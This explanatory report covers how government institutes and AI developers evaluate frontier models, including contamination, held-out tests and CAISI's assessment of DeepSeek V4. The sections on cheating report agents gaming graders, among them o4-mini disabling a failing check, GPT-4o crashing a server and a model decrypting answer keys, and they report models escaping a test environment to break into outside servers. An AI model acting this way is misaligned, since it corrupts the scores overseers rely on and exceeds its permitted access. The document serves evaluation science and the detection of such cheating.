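# Government and developer testing of frontier AI models

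## Who tests frontier models, and how

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies building these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them before release and publish some of the results. Since November 2023, government bodies have tested many of the same models, often with tasks the companies have never seen. The best known of these bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few private organisations do similar work, usually by agreement with the developer.

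Most of this testing is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when directed. It does not measure what the model tends to do on its own, or the strength of its safeguards, the refusals and filters that developers add to prevent misuse. A model that refuses to write attack code in a chat window may still be able to write it, so AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version that the public will use. Testing done before release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

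### From task to score

Tests of hacking skill are a convenient example because they are easy to describe and their grading is mostly mechanical. Many are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained exercises in which a player must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a target computer. The flag might be in a file that only an administrator can open, so the player must first find a flaw that gives them administrator rights. The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies heavily on CTFs because they suit many skills and levels of difficulty and allow automatic scoring, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

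A language model by itself only produces text. The evaluator wraps it in a scaffold so that it can attempt the task. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, passes the results back and handles errors. Model and scaffold together make an agent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, defines an agent in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and determines for itself how to reach its goal. In a CTF, the model reads the task and proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it inside a sandbox (an environment cut off from other systems). The model then reads the output and proposes another command, and the loop repeats until the agent submits the right flag or uses up its budget.

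Evaluators usually set that budget in tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. The size of the budget can change the score a good deal, so two careful evaluators could publish very different scores for the same model on the same tasks. For the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the private evaluator Irregular each ran some of their own unpublished cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the loop. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of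 the time at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to reveal the effect but too small to determine the true success rates. It also notes that results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, suggest extra budget may not help in the same way on all software engineering tasks. An attempt at AISI's full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the total cost grows because an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

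Evaluators need to repeat each task because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) normally ran ten attempts per task; in its later cyber tests, recent models average five attempts. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate for a single task. If an agent's true chance of success is 0.3, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Evaluators have to pool results from many tasks to get a steadier figure.

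A model's score also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. The average success rate in this example is 30%. A measure called pass@k instead counts a task as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 83% for five attempts at *p* = 0.3. The 83% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% to a customer who wants dependable help.

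Evaluators grade a CTF by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. Open-ended work, such as a laboratory protocol, needs a rubric, and evaluators often have another language model apply it after calibrating that model's marks against those of human experts. On hard tasks, all-or-nothing marking gives an agent that completes nine steps out of ten the same score as one that completes none. AISI therefore awards partial points or divides the task into milestones, so that evaluators get some warning before a model crosses a threshold.

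Evaluators still need to check a score against the transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and outputs during the run. The International Network warns of agents that search for the answers online, disable a failing check or find a solution file left in the test environment. A low score can also be misleading if the agent misread the instructions or refused the task. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the AI-assisted tools that CAISI has built to search for cheating in its own evaluations.

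Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model looks weaker than it is if the evaluator does too little elicitation, and stronger if the evaluator fits the prompts to the tasks that produce the final score. The International Network suggests trying out ideas on two to five items, tuning on perhaps 70–80% of the set and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

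Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. A high CTF score is good evidence of skill at CTFs but weaker evidence that an agent could break into a company, because even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation, as the AI Security Institute acknowledges. A real intrusion may involve dozens of steps across many machines, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain many steps into a whole attack. Even in a realistic test, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

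### The developer

A developer reports its own tests, and some outside ones, in a system card, a document released with the model. The developer is better placed than any outsider to learn what the model can do. Its staff can inspect and modify the model's internals, know what went into its training, and can test at every stage instead of waiting for a nearly finished product. They also usually know which prompts and settings produce the model's best performance. Outside testers generally have a fraction of the developer's computing budget, staff and specialised tools.

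The company that tests a model also decides when to release it and what to print in its system card. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this a structural conflict of interest, because a company competing on capability and speed must also judge whether its own product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff may be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early. They add that self-assessment would have limits even without bad incentives, because close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. Several of the co-authors work for outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from more outside auditing. Their account of the incentives is still hard to dispute, because it rests on who makes the release decision and who profits from it.

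### Government testers

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, saying companies could not be left to "mark their own homework". It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has about 200 staff, more than half of them technical.

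By late 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and for the skills a model would need to copy itself or do AI research unaided. It also tries to break models' safeguards and studies effects on society, such as chatbots' ability to shift political opinions. It does not license models and has no regulatory power. In *Early lessons*, AISI described the science of testing as too young for a test to certify a system as safe.

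The American body has had three names. The Commerce Department replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI on 3 June 2025 (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). Like its predecessor, CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship carried out in the name of national security. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order promoting the term "super intelligence" (RedState, *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). By November the centre had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate. The work it published before then carries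 the name CAISI.

That mandate is close to AISI's in some respects and very different in others. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the state of international competition and the AI systems of America's adversaries, including whether they might contain hidden backdoors. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The centre must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards.

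AISI also has much more funding than CAISI. It reports funding of £66 million a financial year, or roughly $88 million at the exchange rate used by The New York Times. That is about nine times the roughly $10 million the newspaper reported for CAISI in 2026. The newspaper compared CAISI's funding with £360 million of British government money, but that figure is not annual.

Government testers' main advantage over developers is that they have no product to sell. A developer may also understand its model thoroughly but know little about what a hostile state's hackers find difficult. Government testers can draw on secret information about who might misuse a model and how. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and some AISI posts require security vetting.

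Government testers see less of the model than developers do and have it for less time. It is not entirely clear how much even AISI sees. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if that access covers testing and safety decisions but not training, though neither source confirms this. AISI estimates that its lightest automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its most thorough work, with expert attackers and sometimes human trials, takes several weeks. Yet Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers seldom get more than a few weeks with an unreleased model and often get only days. AISI tries to compensate by designing its tests, and even drafting the form of its reports, before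 the model arrives.

Pay is another constraint. AISI's staff below the most senior level earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down much higher pay from AI companies. Several of its leaders previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which gives the institute expertise it would struggle to get elsewhere but also close ties to the companies whose models it tests. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

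### Private evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular are among the few private organisations that test frontier models with some special access. They tend to specialise. METR is known for measuring how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human would need, and AISI has borrowed this method for its cyber tests. Irregular maintains its own private set of cyber tasks. For an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its AI, METR reviewed the company's reasoning as well as its model.

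These organisations do not answer to ministers, and they can hire staff and change methods faster than a government department. But they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes independent third parties from contractors. It recommends disclosing whether the developer paid for a test, how much access the tester had and for how long, and whether the tester was free to publish. Readers need these facts to judge whether a result is independent or commissioned.

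Demand for outside evaluation may grow. When the executive order on "super intelligence" appeared, leaders of eight technology companies signed an accord promising, among other things, to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. The auditor or evaluator would assess whether a company's internal controls work as intended, and RedState noted that there is no standard for judging those controls.

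### How interests can bend a result

A developer's commercial interest can distort test results in two directions. The company gains from high scores in coding or research because customers pay for useful models. It gains from low scores on tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because evidence of that ability may delay the release or force the company to pay for stronger safeguards. Results can be distorted even when every figure in the system card is accurate. For example, a company that spends weeks perfecting the prompts for a coding test, then runs its cyberattack test once with default prompts and a small token budget, will overstate the model's usefulness and understate its danger.

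Developers do not always have reason to play down danger, because a claim of dangerous capability can also serve as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Whatever the company's motives, prospective customers also learned that it had a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The claim may be true, but an outsider would still want to check it. AISI published its own findings on the model six days after the announcement.

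Government testers have interests that could bias their results. An institute has some reason to find danger if its budget depends on the belief that AI is dangerous, and a centre charged with promoting American technology and assessing its rivals has some reason to rate Chinese models poorly. Both need companies to keep cooperating, which may discourage blunt criticism. They also choose what to publish, as developers do. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. These are reasons to examine a government's methods as closely as a company's, but they are not evidence that any particular result is wrong.

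Many of the outside testers' tasks are held-out tests, whose tasks and answers the evaluator keeps from developers and the public. This protects against contamination, which covers any way a model gets the answers other than by solving the tasks, and against a developer who might tune a model to the test. It also makes the score harder to check for everyone who has to rely on it. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks for errors or repeat the test, and the developer, who knows the model best, cannot point out that a poor prompt or a faulty tool held it back. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from January 2026, lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as its aims. A held-out test can improve validity, but only by giving up some transparency and reproducibility.

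## How test answers reach models

A score alone doesn't show how a model got its answers, so CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating and published the results in December 2025. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that success no longer demonstrates the skill. The definition applies regardless of the model's motives or whether it broke a stated rule, because exploiting a loophole spoils the measurement either way. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, since a model that follows the intent of its instructions loses points to one that does not.

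CAISI divides cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the solution but would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task.

### CAISI's search of its own records

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used language models to review transcripts because it had too many for its staff to read. Each reviewer model received a transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric listed known ways to cheat on that benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewer reported any suspected cheating with a justification, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10. The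 tool counted a detection if the average confidence of three reviewers was at least 5. Staff then checked by hand every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

Designers of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges hide flags in so many odd places that the reviewers mistook honest solutions for cheating. This continued until CAISI showed them the official write-ups, which describe the intended solutions.

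On Cybench, 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking competitions, models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs. Competitors had posted walkthroughs of many of these tasks online. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models.

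SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. In at least 0.1% of runs, the agent looked up a later version of the code that contained the fix. In another 0.2%, it gamed the grader. For example, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of the program's internal checks fail, and it disabled the check instead.

The highest rate, at least 4.8%, came from CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular known flaw to affect a server in some way. In one task, exploiting the flaw would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and sent random data until the server stopped responding, which the scoring program accepted.

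These rates are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They also average over several models, which hides some differences between them. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o4-mini was responsible for all five cases of grader gaming. That is 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's. CAISI tested different models on each benchmark and gave them different numbers of attempts, so the rates do not show which benchmark is easiest to cheat on. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

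The detected cheating had little effect on most of CAISI's scores. Counting every cheating run on Cybench as a failure would lower the average score by only 0.3 percentage points. CVE-Bench is more worrying, and it is the only one of the three benchmarks that CAISI keeps partly secret. Its internal version has 15 tasks, some public and some private. Secrecy could not have stopped models from crashing the server with a flood of data, because they did not need to know the answer to do so.

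### Answers in training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and a published test can end up in the training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose bug fixes are public. A transcript often gives no sign that a model learned the answer in training.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and had another model check that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini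 did so from a task's identification number alone.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required adding a parameter whose name the task description did not give. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks the industry uses, but this evidence counts against its own model as much as against its competitors' models. The evidence does not show how many of the 500 tasks each model had learned in training.

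That number matters because it determines how far the score is wrong. Suppose a model already knows the answers to a share *c* of the tasks and always gets those right. Let *p* be its true ability, meaning its chance of solving a task it has not seen. Its expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

If a model's true ability *p* is 50% and it knows the answers to a share *c* of 20% of the tasks, its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The leak inflates the score by 10 points rather than 20 because the model would have solved half of the known tasks anyway. In general, the inflation is *c*(1 − *p*), so weaker models gain more from the same leak. A model with a true ability of 90% would gain only two points.

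Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking. A second model with a true ability of 55% and no prior knowledge of the test would score 55% and rank below the contaminated model, whose true ability is 50%. The order reverses once the weaker model knows more than 10% of the tasks. If both models knew 20%, the weaker would score 60% and the stronger 64%, so the order would be correct but the gap would narrow from five points to four.

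Anyone who knew *c* could calculate a model's true ability from its score, but outsiders almost never know *c*. A score of 60% corresponds to a true ability of 60% if *c* is zero, 50% if *c* is 20%, and 33% if *c* is 40%.

Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, but they can miss even exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examined the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that the Olmo team used to report the model's ability. The team has since corrected the error.

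Reworded test items are harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched training data for items that posed the same problem as a test item in different words or code. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. They then trained models on data in which about 4 in 10,000 items were rewordings from one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores on the other half rose by 10–11 points. The rewordings were synthetic because the researchers found none of MuSR in the Olmo data, and the effect varied between benchmarks. Still, training on rewordings of some test items can raise a model's score on other items in the same test, even if those items have not leaked.

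Withholding a test keeps its tasks and answers out of training data unless someone leaks them, but models may still be trained on the material the evaluator used to write it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private genomics test based on published case reports, which may well be in a model's training data. They count five routes of contamination and find that a private test set closes only one, the presence of the test items in training data. However, the count does not measure how much each route inflates scores, and the one that a private test set closes may be among the largest.

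### Selecting models against a test

A developer can also raise a score without training on any answers, by training many versions of a model, running the test on each and releasing the version that does best. Some of that version's lead will be luck. On a test of 100 tasks, the score of a model with a true ability of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If a developer tests 27 versions with that ability and their errors are independent, the best will score about 60% on average, the same as the contaminated model above.

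In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found companies doing something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the replies of two anonymous models. The leaderboard let some companies test versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the role of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several private versions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies does not depend on their view of the leaderboard's rules.

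Meta's reporting of Llama 4's benchmark results had a related problem. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as the company's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. The team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Developers can also tune a model towards a test by training it on similar questions. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

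Withholding the questions makes tuning harder, but it does not prevent selection. Chatbot Arena's users write new questions all the time, so developers could not have memorised them, yet they could still raise their scores by choosing the best of several versions. To prevent this, the evaluator has to withhold the scores too, or limit how often a developer can get them. Singh and colleagues propose a publicly stated limit on how many versions a developer can test privately, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. A government body that tests one nearly finished model gives its developer little information for choosing between versions. It would give more if it tested every draft and reported each score to the developer.

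### Looking answers up during the test

An agent with internet access can find answers that were never in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. The researchers estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. Agents that found the answer were right more than 95% of the time on three of the benchmarks, but only 73% of the time on the harder MedXpertQA, a figure based on just 22 questions. So the formula's assumption that a model always gets known tasks right is only approximate.

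A model that looks up a leaked answer may still have been able to solve the problem without it. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detector flagged 11 more improper solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Withholding a test keeps the official answers off the web, where an agent could most easily find them. The agent may still find an answer in the test environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. A private task may also reuse a real software bug whose fix is public. Cutting the network connection helps, but a very capable agent may get around even that. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the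 servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to look for a benchmark's answers. However, Angulo and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found the attack was aimed at the scoring program.

### The case for withholding tests

The argument for withholding test answers is that most capability evaluations are meant to estimate how a model will do on problems it has not seen. This is hard to dispute for tests of reasoning or research skill, but less clear for some kinds of hacking, where remembering an old flaw in widely used software is part of the ability that worries people.

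The argument then holds only if published tasks reach models even when developers act in good faith. SWE-bench Verified and the ZebraLogic puzzles are good evidence that they do, since the developers involved had ample opportunity to filter them out.

Readers also can't correct for the leak. Most frontier developers keep their training data secret, and the usual filters miss reworded test items, so nobody outside can calculate *c*. Developers and evaluators seldom publish much information that would help. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and only 5% fully reported how they handled test items in training data. The study's two coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the exact percentage means little, but full reports were clearly rare.

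Contamination distorts comparisons between models only if it also differs enough between them to change their ranking. There is less evidence for this. Some difference is likely because developers use different data and filters, but OpenAI's study showed only that all three models had been exposed to some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

If models can memorise public test items, a good score on a public test may reflect ability, memory or both. A secret test rules out memorised items. NIST gives this reason for keeping the data secret in its new AI Technology Evaluation programme, which it says tests models on "blind data". Tests of weapons knowledge have another reason for secrecy, because a good question and its correct answer might help someone build a weapon.

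A secret test can still have a scoring program that is easy to fool, or tasks that closely resemble public ones. It may also stop being secret once the evaluator uses it. Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their own models on Chatbot Arena receive every question that users send to those models. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service sends the developer the tasks.

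### The case for publishing tests

Outsiders can find mistakes in a published test, and even careful tests have many. Three software engineers checked each problem in the pool from which OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of those tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tasks rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Faults like these lower a score, while contamination raises it, so a plausible score may result from two large errors that partly cancel.

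OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company audited the 731 public tasks, found about 30% of them broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best models were already passing 80.3% of these tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if they passed every sound one. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete fixes through. Others have requirements that the instructions leave out, which gives an advantage to a model that has memorized the original fix, as OpenAI had already found with SWE-bench Verified.

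If 30% of a government's secret tasks were broken, only its staff and the few people they trusted could find out. Nothing suggests that officials write better tasks than OpenAI's engineers. CAISI reviewed its own transcripts and found vague and inconsistent instructions, including a CVE-Bench rule that forbade research CAISI considered reasonable.

Publication also lets other people reproduce a score and test more models under the same conditions. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they did not. The leaderboard had published its logs, so when users discovered that agents could find later code in the project's version history, they could check past results. Publication also helps smaller developers and academics, who may never get access to a government tester.

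These benefits are greatest when a test is new and its faults are unknown. Contamination gets worse with time, as copies and discussions of the tasks spread. An evaluator could therefore reasonably publish a test and stop relying on it a year or two later.

### Ways to get some of both

A canary string is a long random string that a test's authors put in every copy of it. Developers can delete any training document that contains the string. *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that evaluators can also check whether a model assigns the string a higher probability than other random strings of the same length. Canary strings work well against accidental leaks, but not if someone removes the string or discusses a task without including it.

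Evaluators can publish the tasks and give out the answers only on request. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends considering this for worked solutions, or at least making them harder for automated programs to collect. OpenAI suggests password protection, which works only if the password stays private. BrowseComp's answers were encrypted, but the key was in public code, and The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found the key during a test and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

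Evaluators can also publish a representative part of the test and hold back the rest. CAISI recommends the same approach for sharing transcripts, so that outsiders can look for mistakes while the evaluator keeps a held-out set. If the two parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part is a sign of contamination. But in the MuSR experiment, training on rewordings of one half raised scores on both. A small gap between public and private scores is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, unless the private tasks come from a different source.

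Fresh tasks avoid most of these problems for a while. A model cannot have memorised tasks that an evaluator wrote after the model finished training. The evaluator can also publish old tasks when it replaces them. But good tasks take experts a long time to write, and scores on different sets of tasks are hard to compare. New tasks may also follow familiar patterns. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models did well on new word problems but often failed when someone changed the names or numbers.

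None of these measures stops an agent from gaming the grader, so CAISI also changed how it runs its tests. Its coding agents now work offline. Its cyber agents can install software and visit approved websites, because testing them without any internet access might understate what an attacker with normal access could do. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, and now tells agents in the CVE-Bench prompt that crashing the server without using the specified flaw counts as a failure. CAISI advises evaluators to enforce such rules by reading transcripts. It advises those who cannot publish their transcripts to disclose at least how they ran the test and looked for cheating.

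## DeepSeek V4 on its developer's tests and on the government's

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. One week later, CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own results as showing that V4 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 performed at the level of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

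DeepSeek itself claimed less than that. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4 trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months and acknowledged that closed models were slightly better on public tests of agents. Its estimate therefore differed from CAISI's by two to five months, rather than six. But a reader who looked only at DeepSeek's scores could easily have read them as CAISI did. On SWE-bench Verified, the public bug-fixing test, DeepSeek listed 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6.

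A few months may matter for policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

### How CAISI tested V4

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains, and kept the agent software and token budgets the same for every model.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
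|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
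| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

PortBench is CAISI's own secret test of software engineering. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. CAISI used the test's semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish. CAISI calls both sets uncontaminated, but this is less certain for ARC-AGI-2 because a limited number of outside parties may have seen the semi-private set.

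CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the table does show V4 beating Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. CAISI was less even-handed in the chart that compares its findings with DeepSeek's. One half shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, and the other shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lags. Anyone who saw the chart alone would think V4 weaker than CAISI found it to be.

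Open weights made the evaluation much simpler to arrange. CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers under its own control, so DeepSeek could not refuse the test, set a deadline or ask to approve the findings, and it received none of the prompts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese model two months later, describes querying closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud services. But if CAISI tested V4's American rivals the same way, the PortBench tasks left its servers during those tests and were less well protected from the American developers than from DeepSeek. There is no sign that either company trained on the tasks, and a contract may forbid it.

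An evaluator can run a model with the wrong settings and mistake the resulting low scores for a sign that the model is weak. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and checked its installation by repeating GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. V4 scored 90%, close to the 90.1% that DeepSeek had reported. This is good evidence that V4 was working properly when it answered single questions, but weaker evidence for PortBench and the hacking tasks, where the score also depends on the agent software and the token budget.

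### From nine scores to one

To say that V4 was eight months behind, CAISI had to combine the results into a single measure of ability. It used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

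*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are *p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(*θ* − *δ*). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), because the difficulty cancels out. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

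CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's (3^(460/200)).

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4's, which doesn't mean it solves 12.5 times as many tasks. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. If V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 58% of the time. If V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, so the two models look almost equal, which is one reason easy benchmarks make the gap look small.

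CAISI gives each rating a 95% margin of 28 points. Combining the two margins gives a ratio between about 10 and 16. Rounding also affects the ratio slightly. In later reports, CAISI equates 400 points with ten times the odds, which would make the ratio 14 instead of 12.5.

It is even less certain that one number can describe a model. Opus 4.6's rating of 999 is 199 points above V4's, so the formula gives Opus three times V4's odds of success on each task. Yet V4 did slightly better on all three mathematics tests. V4 is strong in mathematics and much weaker in hacking and abstract puzzles, so its rating depends on how much each subject counts.

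CAISI gave the five domains equal weight. Averaging the scores in the table with those weights puts Opus 4.6 about 8 points ahead of V4. If each of the nine benchmarks counts equally, mathematics makes up a third of the total instead of a fifth, and the lead shrinks to about 5 points. Both weightings are reasonable, but CAISI's gives a lot of influence to the single cyber benchmark and the single reasoning benchmark. V4's cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking tasks on V4 and used the item response model to infer the overall score.

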